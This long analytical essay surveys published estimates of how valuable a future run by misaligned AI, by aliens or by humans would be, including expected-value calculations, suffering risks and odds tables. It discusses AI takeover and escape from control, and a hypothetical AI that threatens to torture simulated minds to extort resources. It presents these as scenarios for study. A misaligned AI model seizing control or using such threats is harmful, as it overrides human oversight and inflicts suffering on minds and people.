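He places alien species on a scale. Species at one end turn galaxies into something as pointless as paperclips. Those at the other end are "brethren", whose aims are very unlike ours but produce something we would be right to celebrate. He guesses that a lot more species are near the brethren end, though he wouldn't be surprised to be wrong. Even so, he expects a large drop in value from humans to aliens, and another from aliens to misaligned AI.

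### Aliens without feelings

Most of these brethren might not be conscious. Soares thinks evolutionary accidents made humans conscious, including a mental shortcut that gives us a somewhat mistaken picture of ourselves. If his view of consciousness is roughly right, he thinks there is only a quarter to a third chance that many advanced alien species are conscious. He thinks consciousness is much rarer among misaligned AIs. He guesses that unconscious brethren are the most common kind of alien, followed by unconscious makers of valueless stuff and then conscious brethren.

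A total utilitarian who cares about well-being can't simply adopt Soares's favorable view of aliens. Soares suspects that people would, on reflection, value an unconscious civilization for its history, culture and conversation. If well-being requires experience, that civilization is worth no more than paperclips. Nearly all of x would then come from the minority of aliens who can feel. They could still make x much larger than a if misaligned AIs almost never feel anything. But Barnett argues that consciousness probably arose separately in octopuses and humans. If he is right, both x and a are higher, and this reason for preferring aliens is weaker.

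Soares also expects much of the value of aliens to come from their dealings with us. He would rather humans share the universe with them than have all of it. One reader replied that if meeting aliens is so wonderful, humans could create some by simulating evolution, and could even give them a good part of the available space. The value of these dealings does not belong in x when we compare extinction with takeover, because after an extinction no humans would be around to meet the aliens, who would have to be valuable on their own.

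Having more in common with us could also make aliens worse. A species that feels pleasure and pain is more likely to have goals that involve them, and so to produce extremes of either, whereas an AI that wants only paperclips would be indifferent to anyone's suffering. Soares guesses that aliens' similarities to us do more good than harm on average, but he is generalizing from humans alone, who have produced both kindness and sadism.

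### What an AI learns from humans

Aliens would have evolved, as we did, but an AI made on Earth may have been trained on millions of human books that no alien has read. If it absorbed human values from them, as Barnett suggests in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, its values might be closer to ours than any alien's would be, even if it was misaligned.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that humans should prefer a human future to an alien one because our considered values might depend on things like human culture or the biological structure of the human brain. The same examples help to compare aliens with AI. If culture matters most, the AI has the advantage because it learned from ours, but if values depend on having a body that can be hurt, children to raise and neighbors to rely on, aliens have the advantage.

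Soares's argument is most convincing for an AI whose final goals come from being rewarded for success at tasks. It is weaker for an AI that keeps some of the motives of the people it first learned to imitate. But human writing records greed and cruelty as well as kindness, so resembling us closely is not enough to make an AI better than an alien.

### Are humans a typical species?

Riché's Civ-Similarity Hypothesis may make x easier to estimate. The hypothesis, from *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, is that a civilization descended from humans would produce about as much expected value per unit of resources as other expanding civilizations. If this is true, we can learn how well aliens would use resources by estimating the value of our own future.

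His first reason is that we know very little about how a species' ancestry affects what its civilization does billions of years later. He argues that if we have no evidence about whether humans are better or worse than usual, we should expect them to be average.

Another civilization could have the same expected value as ours even if civilizations differ in value. One reader of a related essay imagined three species whose civilizations would be worth 1, 2 and 3. Humans are worth 2, and as far as we know, either of the others is equally likely to replace them. The outcome would be better or worse than a human one, but its expected value is also 2.

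Riché's second reason is that very few species get to expand, and those that do may resemble one another. *The convergent path to the stars*, a later essay in his series, describes a sequence of races in which the winners take nearly everything. Life based on the chemistry that produces it fastest spreads through most of space before any other kind can. Only some planets suit that life, and usually only one species on a planet builds a technological civilization. Within that species, regions with good farmland and waterways get ahead, then countries that value science and trade, then a few technology companies. Perhaps ten people, or ten thousand, end up with most of the influence over the AI that will lead the expansion. Riché thinks we can predict a fair amount about them, such as that they are intelligent, good at working with others, and eager for power or status.

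He adds that similar problems tend to produce similar solutions. Animals need something like pleasure and pain to make them eat and avoid injury. Cooperation can evolve when creatures help their relatives, return favors, live in close-knit groups or gain from a good reputation, and when cooperative groups outcompete others. Any large society has to discourage free riding and ensure that people who act on others' behalf can be trusted. Species that fail badly at cooperation may destroy themselves before they can leave their home planet.

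We can infer more from these pressures about what expanding species can do than about what they want from distant galaxies. A society needs honest accountants to build a spaceship, but a theocracy or a society devoted to making paperclips could have them too. Another reader pointed out that even strong and uniform selection can produce very different results, in both biological and cultural evolution. Riché presents *The convergent path to the stars* as a case for similarity that omits counterarguments, and he claims only that aliens are more constrained than people tend to assume.

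In the earlier essay, he gave two ways the hypothesis could fail. We may already know something unusual about humans and how it affects the long-term future, or we may care only about our own precise values. If alien values vary much more widely than human ones, and we succeed in building AI that carries out ours, a human future would be much better by our standards.

A commenter objected that people can influence humanity's future but not that of aliens. Riché replied that the hypothesis compares what civilizations are expected to produce, not how much anyone can change it. The reply is fair, but someone who expects moral persuasion to work should include its effects in h. Aliens may have reformers too, and their expected success should be included in x.

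### Compassion compared with what?

Compassion is the best candidate for a trait that is unusual in humans. Tomasik thought a replacement species might be kinder than us if it resembled bonobos, but much less kind if it resembled chimpanzees or killer whales. On balance he expected a replacement to be less compassionate, since humans value compassion a lot and a random species probably values something else more. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that any species able to settle space would have to stop fighting and would therefore be fairly moral. Tomasik replied that it might keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty that did not extend beyond its own group.

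Humans are the only species we know of that has built a civilization, so comparisons with other animals are weak evidence about aliens. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that we can only guess whether alien civilizations would be more compassionate or cooperative than ours. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché quotes, lists evidence on both sides from the human record. People have gradually extended moral concern from their tribe to other humans and partly to animals, but they have also committed genocides and built factory farms, and they are unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate. If impartial concern for others comes from a few peculiar human cultures, most aliens may lack it. But those cultures may have arisen from economic conditions that other civilizations would share.

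Anyone who answers this question, human or alien, is also biased toward their own species. They learned their values from it, so they will probably find it unusually devoted to whatever they think is important. Humans rate humans highly for compassion, and intelligent ants might rate ants highly for loyalty to the nest. Both could be right by their own standards. Whether this bias should worry us depends on whether there is a standard independent of what each species values.

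### How metaethics changes the answer

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If intelligent beings tend to discover these truths and act on them, humans and aliens may want much the same future after enough reflection. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist. Finnveden points out that, on this view, humans are more likely than aliens to share your values because you are human, although goals might converge for other reasons.

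Soares takes the second view. He thinks our values, including our wish to be fair to creatures unlike ourselves, are written in our brains if they are written anywhere. Someone who welcomes strange minds is therefore acting on a human value, and can consistently prefer a galaxy full of friendly aliens to one full of paperclips. But he also considers human values fragile, and a species that evolved separately would probably share only some of them, so he expects enormous differences in value between civilizations that evolved independently.

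Brauner and Grosse-Holz represent agreement between two sets of values as the angle between two arrows. Arrows pointing the same way represent agents who want what we would want on reflection, opposite arrows represent agents who want exactly what we would hate, and arrows at right angles represent agents who care about things that mean nothing to us. If aliens' values don't converge with ours, they are much more likely to be at right angles to ours than opposite, because there are so many things to want. Their civilization would then do good or harm mainly through side effects, much like one run by an indifferent AI.

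Metaethics determines whether aliens have a large advantage over AI. If every sufficiently intelligent mind discovers the moral truth and obeys it, a misaligned AI will too, and h, a and x are all about equal. If no two kinds of mind converge, the values of aliens and AIs are both far from ours. The advantage is largest in intermediate cases, where convergence requires something that evolution tends to produce and training does not, such as feeling pain or having to live with others.

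Even a modest chance of such convergence can account for most of x. Suppose evolved aliens would be as good as humans if convergence happens and a hundredth as good if it doesn't. Someone who gives convergence a 20 percent chance should expect the aliens to be about 21 percent as good as humans, and nearly all of that comes from the case where the aliens agree with us. This calculation assumes that a human future is worth the same in both cases, which is a disputable way to compare rival views about ethics.

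Another possibility is Bostrom's idea of the cosmic host, in which the preferences of advanced civilizations might create norms that we and our AIs should follow. If so, aliens who helped set those norms might count as using space well even if we disliked the result. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that the idea needs better support for its assumptions about the motives of advanced AIs and aliens, and about whether their thinking converges.

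### Selection for the urge to expand

Some values may be common among expanding civilizations simply because they lead to expansion. Jim Buhler makes this argument in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), building on an idea of Robin Hanson's. A civilization that values expansion for its own sake will probably take more space than one that worries about polluting space, so civilizations with the first kind of values will control more of the universe.

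This selection can happen between civilizations or within one. Buhler expects selection within a civilization to be much stronger, because it can continue over many generations of settlers. Hanson described a frontier where nobody owns the next star until they reach it, and where the settlers in front eventually value little except staying in front. The process would stop if a civilization fixed its values permanently before it had gone far.

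In *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, Buhler (2023) applies the argument to compassion. He imagines two groups that value pleasure, one that also wants to avoid suffering and one that doesn't mind it. Before expanding, the first group has to consider whether its workers will suffer, whether expansion will lead to terrible wars, and whether someone cruel might seize what it builds, while the second can leave at once. If both are racing for the same stars, Buhler expects the second group to take more of them, whether the groups are human or alien.

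Carl Shulman earlier gave a reason to expect less selection. Patient agents who want a universe of rich, happy lives can settle space first and create those lives later, so they should expand almost as fast as agents who want only to spread. Buhler accepts much of this argument for agents who want to create happiness, but he thinks it works less well for those who want to avoid suffering, because a civilization has to decide how to treat its workers and rivals while it is still expanding.

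How much this matters depends on how much a civilization loses by being careful. A short delay for planning makes little difference, but traveling 1 percent more slowly would reduce the volume a civilization could fill by roughly 3 percent, because volume grows with the cube of distance. If nearly everyone travels close to the speed of light, as one of Buhler's readers suggested, selection between civilizations will be weak. Another reader noted that selection would be severe if some essential technology could be built only by causing suffering, because compassionate civilizations would then have to either cause that suffering or stop competing.

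Selection within civilizations could make aliens and misaligned AIs much more alike. If neither locks in its values early, both may end up with frontier settlers who care about little besides expansion, and the kindness that Soares hopes evolution gave some aliens would be lost. If both preserve their values, their different origins will still affect how they use resources.

### Aliens who lost control of their own AI

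So far, "aliens" has meant evolved species or their chosen descendants, but x also includes AIs that escaped their makers. Soares guesses that one third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He says he has little argument for this figure, but his general sense is that the problem is hard but not extremely hard, and that many species may be smarter or better coordinated than humans. A hive-mind species, for example, might have no rival developers to race against.

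In a comment on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Will Aldred noted that alignment failures would partly undo the effects of evolution and culture. Natural selection and the demands of social life may narrow what biological species want, but a misaligned AI could have almost any goal.

Let w be the value per unit of resources that aliens produce if they keep control, and let m be the share of alien resources held by escaped AIs. If those AIs are about as good as one that escaped from us, then

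x = (1 − m)·w + m·a

and the gap between aliens and AI is

x − a = (1 − m)(w − a)

With m at one-third, the gap is two-thirds of what it would be if no aliens ever lost control. For example, if w is 0.3 and a is zero, x is 0.2. An AI that learned from humans might be better by our standards than one that learned from aliens, which would narrow the gap further.

This makes takeover look slightly less bad compared with extinction. Takeover is better than extinction if our AI would be at least 64 percent as good as the aliens who would replace it, assuming Finnveden's recovered share of 64 percent and no escaped AIs among the aliens. If escaped AIs held a third of alien resources, our AI would have to be only 54 percent as good as the aliens who kept control of their AIs.

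The share of species that lose control can differ from m, because some of their AIs, or some of the other species, might never expand. Assuming equal territories, if a third of species lose control and half of the resulting AIs expand, along with all the other species, m is one fifth. If all of the AIs expand but only half of the other species do, m is one half.

The same reasoning affects Riché's hypothesis. His comparison covers every expanding civilization descended from humans, including those run by an AI that took over, whereas h covers only futures in which humans keep control. If humans are a perfectly typical species, h equals w, not x. Even then, with m at one third and a at zero, aliens would be worth only two-thirds as much as a human-controlled civilization.

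If humans lost control of AI, that would also be evidence about aliens. Suppose alignment is either so hard that 90 percent of species lose control of their AI or so easy that only 10 percent do, and that the two seem equally likely at first. If we then learned that humans had lost control, the chance that alignment is hard would rise to 90 percent, and we should expect about 82 percent of other species to lose control too. Soares is pessimistic about humanity but more hopeful about aliens, which makes sense only if humans are unusually bad at alignment or unusually rushed. Otherwise, in the scenarios where an AI is most likely to take over Earth, most of the aliens it would keep out are also misaligned AIs.

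## Could a successor civilization be worse than an empty universe?

In most of the examples so far, a successor civilization was worth at least as much as empty space. It would be worth less if the suffering in it outweighed everything good, and h, a or x would then be negative. Sotala and Gloor (2017) call the danger of severe suffering on an astronomical scale a suffering risk, or s-risk. They argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that people with many different values share an interest in preventing them. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence* describes the severity of such a risk as "hellish", one step worse than extinction, which it calls "terminal".

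Someone can be hopeful about humans and still expect a successor to be worse than an empty universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz show how by counting the good a civilization does separately from the harm. They assume that a non-human civilization would do less of both, because it would care less about the things we care about, and that its ratio of good to harm would be lower. Suppose a human civilization would do 60 units of good and 40 of harm, for a net value of 20. An alien civilization with half the total and half the ratio would do about 21 units of good and 29 of harm, for a net value of about −7. If the aliens cared so little about minds that their total was a twentieth of ours, with the ratio still half of ours, the net value would be about −0.7. Indifference lowers the ratio of good to harm, but it also shrinks the total, which brings the net value closer to zero.

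### Suffering among workers

Sotala and Gloor's main worry is a ruler that doesn't care whether its workers suffer. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behavior, so it may be the simplest way to make a mind avoid damage. A superintelligent AI that built robots or software workers might make them able to feel pain if that was the most efficient way to make them serve its goals. Humans evolved empathy while living among equals whose help they needed, but an AI with no equals might have no reason to develop it. Sotala and Gloor conclude that the AI's workers could suffer vastly more than those of an advanced human civilization.

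How much suffering a successor civilization would contain depends on how simple a suffering mind can be. If a short program can suffer, an indifferent ruler might create immense numbers of them without noticing. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, fewer programs would suffer.

Animals are a poor guide to how bad these lives would be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, drawing on ideas from Shulman, give several reasons why evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. Animals escape from pain as fast as they can, so a brief pain has to be strong for them to learn as much from it as from a long pleasure. One injury can reduce an animal's number of descendants by more than any one meal could increase it. Pleasures also fade, because an animal that enjoyed eating forever would never do anything else. None of this applies to a designed mind, so nobody knows whether an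 artificial worker's life would be good or bad by default.

One advantage humans have is some concern for others' suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even slight concern could prevent most of the suffering of a civilization's workers, because the civilization could do so and still keep most of their output. But humans might not extend that concern to software. In a 2021 critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large new source of suffering would have been profoundly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. Artificial minds are even stranger to us than animals are, so he thinks we could easily repeat the mistake.

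An AI that obeyed us perfectly would not prevent this. Sotala and Gloor point out that an AI whose makers told it to care only about humans could be indifferent to every other mind. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) argue that AI aligned with society's present values could preserve or even lock in our moral blind spots.

Humans might also take wildlife with them into space, causing suffering that a misaligned AI would have little reason to cause. Most small animals die young, often painfully. DiGiovanni imagines a one-in-a-million chance that humans spread wildlife, or simulations of it, across the equivalent of a million Earths. In expectation, that adds one Earth's worth of wild animals, so even this remote possibility matters if their lives are bad.

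Aliens who evolved in groups would probably have some empathy, but their artificial workers would be as strange to them as ours are to us. If nothing else differed, a misaligned AI would therefore be more likely than humans or aliens to be indifferent to its workers.

### Cruelty as a goal

Deliberately created suffering would be much worse, for a given amount of resources, than suffering that results from neglect, just as minds designed for happiness could be far happier than minds designed for work. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that a human brain uses only about 20 percent of the body's energy, and that only a fraction of this goes to conscious experience, with even less going to its most intense moments. A mind built purely to suffer might suffer orders of magnitude more for the same energy. If the factor were a hundred, a ruler who devoted 1 percent of all resources to cruelty would do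 as much harm as one who made the entire workforce miserable.

Some humans are sadistic, hateful or vengeful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think kindness is much more common, and that laws restrain the cruel minority. If 5 percent of people wanted to hurt some powerless group and the other 95 percent objected, many societies would let far fewer than 5 percent do it. This protection disappears if one person rules everyone. DiGiovanni mentions dictators who could live forever, and Davidson's worry about human takeover is especially relevant here, since the people who seize power may be unusually vengeful.

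An AI with a random goal would rarely want anyone to suffer. As Brauner and Grosse-Holz put it, a paperclip maximizer has no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as we have none to paperclips. But an AI that learned from human writing would not have random goals. It would know what punishment is, and its training might leave it with a distorted version of our wish to see wrongdoers punished. Aliens may have a similar wish if punishing cheats helped their ancestors cooperate. Deliberate cruelty therefore seems more likely among evolved species, and among AIs that resemble them, than in an AI whose goals have nothing to do with minds.

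### Why similar values can be more dangerous

This gives people who fear suffering a reason to worry about agents that are nearly like us. An agent that cares about minds will create many of them, and its mistakes will harm them. It may also care about the right things in the wrong way. Tomasik, for example, thinks that he and future generations might come to believe that fundamental physics contains some form of feeling. But he expects that they would want to make physics livelier, while he would want it to contain less suffering. By his standards, the future would then be better if they had never thought about it.

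Tomasik also asks whether AI inspired by human values would cause more suffering than rogue AI. A rogue AI might have less compassion, but an AI inspired by human values would probably fill more of space with feeling creatures, because humans like them. DiGiovanni cites Tomasik's discussion and judges, "very tentatively", that unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Sotala and Gloor's argument about workers suggests the reverse, since they have in mind an AI that needs enormous numbers of feeling workers. If its workers felt nothing, as Soares expects, the rogue AI would cause less suffering, though its future would contain nothing good.

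### Threats between civilizations

A civilization that is indifferent to suffering might still create it to get its way. Suppose an indifferent AI meets a civilization that would give up a galaxy to prevent the torture of a billion people. The AI can create a billion minds and threaten to torture them unless it gets the galaxy. If the civilization refuses, the AI gains nothing directly from carrying out the threat, but it might do so to make its next threat more credible.

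A threat to cause suffering works only on someone who cares about suffering. If one AI wanted paperclips and another wanted staples, each could threaten to destroy what the other had made, and nobody would suffer. A compassionate human civilization would be a much better target for threats of suffering. A commenter on DiGiovanni's critique suggested that humans could make space worse for this reason. Aliens who cared only about multiplying might do less harm than compassionate humans whose AIs escalated a conflict and ended up doing the opposite of what the humans wanted. If someone else causes suffering only because humans would make concessions to stop it, the harm counts against h, even though no human chose it.

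Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognize the danger of such blackmail, especially where altruistic and indifferent agents coexist. They expect it to use few resources, because conflict is bad for everyone, and they point out that the same agents could also trade. DiGiovanni is less reassured, because game theory offers several explanations of how rational agents can fail to make deals that would benefit them all, and he thinks AIs could fail in the same ways.

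A misaligned AI seems more likely than a human-controlled civilization to make threats of this kind, and less likely to be a worthwhile target for them. Aliens could make such threats or receive them, so whether human control increases or reduces these threats overall depends on what the aliens are like. Replacing humans with an indifferent AI would add a potential blackmailer if the aliens are decent, but would remove a potential victim if they are indifferent.

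### How much weight to give suffering

DiGiovanni's main complaint about Brauner and Grosse-Holz is that they treat happiness and suffering as if enough of one could always make up for the other. This leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It compares a world of extremely happy people who never suffer with a second world, where an even larger number of people are in constant agony and a vast additional population has lives barely worth living. If that additional population is large enough, its tiny amounts of happiness add up to more than the agony and the first world's happiness combined, so a total utilitarian has to prefer the second world.

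Giving suffering extra weight does not solve this problem. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, ten times as many barely good lives will make the second world better again. DiGiovanni therefore defends views on which some suffering is so intense that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. An obvious objection is that these views would reject a near-utopia because of a tiny chance that one person in it suffers that badly. DiGiovanni replies that ordinary total utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it can prefer near-certain agony to a perfect world if the agony comes with a tiny chance of enough happiness.

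For anyone who weighs happiness against suffering, whether the human future is good overall depends on the ratio of happiness to suffering and on how much more weight they give to suffering. Suppose the future would contain 20 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. A person who thinks suffering matters ten times as much as happiness would welcome it, while a person who thinks it matters 50 times as much would not. On the views DiGiovanni defends, no ratio would be high enough. He finds it plausible that a future spread across the galaxies would contain an astronomical number of miserable lives, even if most lives were good.

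He adds an argument for people with more ordinary views, many of whom think that a good future must combine many things, such as knowledge, freedom and friendship as well as pleasure, but that pain alone can make a future bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compared a world of intense, mindless pleasure with a world of intense physical pain. The first seems better than nothing but not very good, while the second seems terrible. A civilization that missed most of the ingredients of a good future might therefore achieve 1 percent of the possible good and still contain 2 percent of the possible suffering. This makes Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument about how easily humans could miss most of the value more troubling, since a future that did so might be worse than nothing.

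Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that human expansion into space could be good even for people who care mainly about suffering, because humans might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. They guess that there is a 20 percent chance of this, and that humans would then spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relief. They also guess that people would spend 40 times as much on aims we would approve of as on aims directly opposed to ours. In expectation, relief would then use about 5 percent of those resources and the creation of new suffering 2.5 percent, so humans would reduce suffering overall. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most, because people who mean to help may do so by creating more life. At 10 to 1, relief would use 4.5 percent and new suffering 10 percent, so humans would increase suffering overall.

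The other answer is that whoever replaced us would be worse than we would be. How much worse they would have to be depends on how likely they are to take the space, as in Finnveden's calculation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that the chance is 30 percent, so the replacements would have to be more than three times as bad as we would be. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone knows enough about aliens to be confident that they would be that bad.

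DiGiovanni concludes that the value of reducing extinction risk is not robustly positive. He strongly opposes trying to increase the risk, because he thinks doing so would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, be uncooperative toward people with other values, and perhaps make other catastrophes more likely. He would rather people worked on making the future less cruel.

### Greenblatt and Dai on the sign of a

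In a 2024 post in *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked whether the value of a world run by misaligned AI "rounds to zero" or is still substantial. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thought it would be considerably better than nobody ever using the resources, but probably somewhat worse than leaving the space for aliens. In the symbols used here, he thinks a is above zero but probably below s·x.

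Greenblatt guessed that about half of this positive value would come from acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's behavior. For example, an AI in our region might want paperclips, while a civilization too far away for any contact wants happy lives. Each might work out that the other probably exists and how it would reason. The AI could then create some happy lives, expecting that civilizations like the distant one make some paperclips for AIs that do so. Neither side can check or enforce the bargain. It makes sense only if each side can predict the other well and treats its own choice as evidence of what the other does, as evidential decision theory recommends.

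Trade of this kind benefits both sides most when each cares a lot about what happens in the other's region. If each cares three times as much about the other's region as about its own, and each fills its own region with what the other wants, both end up with three times what they would have had alone. In a later conversation on the Redwood Research blog, Greenblatt said the trade in the paperclip case would be purely acausal, so any good it did would depend on civilizations elsewhere that wanted good lives and had something to offer.

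Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written widely on decision theory, asked why Greenblatt thought either half was positive. Dai was very uncertain, but his best guess was that the expected value of a misaligned AI controlling the universe is negative, partly because he gives some weight to views that prioritize reducing suffering.

Greenblatt saw no strong reason to think a misaligned AI would want extreme suffering. He expected it to produce approximately nothing of value in most cases and something good in a few. Incidental suffering would probably be far less bad, per unit of computation, than the best experiences are good. He thought the worst possible experiences might be five times as bad as the best are good, but he considered even that ratio fairly balanced.

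Whether a factor of five matters depends on how often someone tries to create the best or the worst experiences. If a civilization devoted 40 times as many resources to the best experiences as to the worst, the harm would cancel an eighth of the good. At 10 to 1 it would cancel half, and below 5 to 1 the harm would exceed the good. An AI that aims at neither could have slightly positive or slightly negative value, depending on what its workers experience.

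They also disagreed about whether contact with distant civilizations would mostly involve trade or threats. Each side in a negotiation may want to commit to a tough demand before the other does, and if both rush, they may commit to incompatible demands. Greenblatt thought an agent could probably avoid this with a simple rule. It could promise that once it understood what a reasonable policy would have been, it would act as if it had followed that policy all along. He didn't think it was obvious that this would work, and Dai was less optimistic.

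Dai worried more about what a misaligned AI would do to the rest of reality. Some distant AIs might be open to manipulation by agents who can only predict them, and a misaligned AI could compete with better civilizations to take control of them. He also thought that our universe may be so small compared with everything that exists that most of the good or harm done by a civilization from Earth would come from this distant influence. That influence would probably be good if the civilization were aligned and bad if it were misaligned. The harm a misaligned AI did far away could then far outweigh any good it did here in return for something it wanted.

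Greenblatt replied that a small universe also gives its ruler little to bargain with, because others will do things for us only in proportion to how much they care about what happens here. He agreed that most of the value or harm might well come from acausal trade, but for a different reason: civilizations care about different universes to very different degrees. He guessed that agents would extort no more than 5 percent of usable resources and that gains from trade might be worth about 10 percent of the value of our universe, but called himself "wildly uncertain" about both figures.

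No evidence settles this dispute, but someone who accepts causal decision theory can ignore most of it. Anyone else who compares a successor civilization with an empty universe has to include effects outside the region the AI controls. Those effects could be negative even if every mind inside the region were happy.

### When a negative value changes the decision

If the AI expands just as humans would, averting takeover is worth R(h − a), so a negative a adds to the benefit of human control. A negative h can make that benefit disappear or turn it into a loss. In these invented cases, R is 1 and the recovered share s is 0.64, as before:

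| h | a | x | Averting takeover, e = 1 | Averting extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.18 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

In the top row, takeover is worse than extinction because the AI turns empty space into something harmful. In the middle row, humans do more harm than the AI, so averting takeover makes the far future worse. In the bottom row, human expansion is just as bad as in the middle row, but averting either takeover or extinction does good because the successors are even worse.

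Someone who thinks the human future would be bad should therefore prefer takeover only if they also think the AI would do less harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that even very pessimistic people would probably favor preventing extinction by misaligned AI, because the AI would also colonize space and would probably do it worse. DiGiovanni tentatively judges that the AI would cause slightly less suffering, which implies the opposite answer for someone who counts only suffering. Such a person would favor preventing takeover if they expected the AI to use vast numbers of suffering workers, but would prefer takeover if they expected it to fill space with machines that feel nothing.

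## What numbers have people put on the comparison?

Most writers who compare a human future with an AI or alien one use words such as "valueless" or "substantial", but a few have given figures. These are all personal guesses, because nobody has observed a civilization spread across galaxies. The people who gave them admit this: Soares called his "rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", and Greenblatt called his "incredibly unconfident". The numbers are still useful because others can check them against each writer's other beliefs.

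| Author and date | Moral view | Assumptions held fixed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2022 | His own values after reflection, including concern for strange minds | Each civilization controls the same region; the humans and aliens have solved alignment | Aliens worth about 2 to 9 percent of the human future, misaligned AI about zero (converted from his odds below) |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | His own values after reflection | The AI has gained most power; acausal trade does not count | Misaligned AI worth about a sixth of human control, on the likeliest reading |
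| Dai, 2024 | Uncertain, with some weight on preventing suffering | The AI controls the universe; its influence on distant civilizations counts | Misaligned AI worth less than zero, with no figure |
| Barnett, 2024 | Total utilitarianism | A civilization from Earth expands either way | Alignment work "plausibly approximately neutral" |
| Riché, 2025 | Impartial concern for the long-term future | Nothing from Earth expands; our choices govern those of our copies | Other civilizations make up about 75 percent of the loss |
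| Bentham's Bulldog, 2026 | An objective moral standard, if there is one | Humans keep control and ignore good moral advice | Human future worth perhaps less than 1 percent of the best possible |

These estimates use different units. Soares and Bentham's Bulldog measure against the best possible future, Greenblatt against a future he controls, and Riché against an ordinary human one. Bentham's Bulldog estimates only h, the human side of the comparison, so we can't use that figure to judge whether an AI would do better or worse. We need to convert the others to a common unit before comparing them.

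### From odds to values

Soares gave odds rather than values. A colleague asked him to sort possible futures into seven classes and say how likely each class was under four kinds of control. Here are his odds as rounded percentages. A dash means he gave the class almost no chance.

| Class | What it means | Humans with aligned superintelligence | Humans who never build superintelligence | Aliens | Misaligned AI |
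|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95 percent of the potential value | Nearly 100 | 14 | 1 | – |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as space full of glorious human civilizations | – | 68 | 1 | – |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as space full of lives like a fairly happy person's in 2022 | – | 3 | 43 | – |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than empty space, with a lot of experience | – | 7 | 22 | 10 |
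| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no experience | – | 7 | 27 | 90 |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space | – | 1 | 5 | – |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | – | – | – | – |

For aliens, his original odds over the first six classes were 1:1:40:20:25:5, which gives Pretty Good 40 parts out of 92, or 43 percent. For misaligned AI, he gave one part to Conscious Meh and nine to Unconscious Meh.

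To turn these odds into an expected value, we have to decide how much better one class is than another. Soares didn't say, so the two scales below are illustrations. On the steep scale, each step down from Strong Utopia loses nine-tenths of the value. The gentle scale gives ordinary good futures much more value. Both give zero to the two "meh" classes.

| Scale | Strong Utopia | Weak Utopia | Pretty Good | Weak Dystopia | Score for humans without superintelligence | Score for aliens | Score for misaligned AI |
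|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.016 | About 0 |
| Gentle | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.48 | 0.09 | About 0 |

The aliens' score on the steep scale, for example, is (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.01 − 5 × 0.01) / 92. About two-thirds of that score comes from the 1 percent chance of a Strong Utopia. On the gentle scale, nearly all of the aliens' score comes from the 43 percent chance of a Pretty Good future. Someone who accepts all of Soares's odds could therefore still be unsure by a factor of six how good aliens are.

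Soares wrote that leaving space to aliens would lose "orders of magnitude" of value even compared with humans who never built superintelligence. His odds suggest a smaller gap. Humans without superintelligence score 13 times as much as aliens on the steep scale and 5 times as much on the gentle one. If a Weak Dystopia counts as no worse than empty space, the ratio cannot exceed about 37 on any scale. He said he had not thought about the numbers for long, so "orders of magnitude" may be closer to his view than the odds are.

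A strict hedonist, who values only experience, should rate alien futures lower than either score does. Soares thinks it more likely than not that few advanced species are conscious, yet he gives aliens a 43 percent chance of a Pretty Good future. He therefore seems to expect many good alien futures to contain little or no experience. If two-thirds of the Pretty Good futures were like that, and a hedonist scored them zero, the score for alien futures would fall from 0.09 to 0.03 on the gentle scale.

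The zero for misaligned AI is also uncertain. Soares rounded any chance below half a percent to roughly nothing. This usually doesn't matter, but a 0.4 percent chance of a Strong Utopia would be worth 0.004, a quarter of the aliens' total score on the steep scale. A Conscious Meh future may also be worth more than zero, since the class includes everything between empty space and Pretty Good, but Soares doesn't expect many such futures. He was about 90 percent sure that, out of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1 percent would be conscious.

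One reader of his essay thought the main danger was a future worse than empty space, and gave misaligned AI a 10 percent chance of Conscious Meh, 60 percent of Unconscious Meh and 30 percent of Weak Dystopia. Without deferring to other people's opinions, the reader would have split most of the probability about evenly between the last two. The reader argued that developers train AI on goals that involve people, such as predicting what humans will do, but that aren't what we actually want. An AI that pushed such a goal to extremes might fill space with distorted versions of things we care about. Someone replied that far more of the ways to arrange matter that relate to predicting humans lack consciousness than include it, so even this kind of training would seldom lead an AI to build minds. The reader's odds give misaligned AI a value of −0.003 on the steep scale and −0.06 on the gentle one,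 where it is about two-thirds as far below empty space as Soares's aliens are above it.

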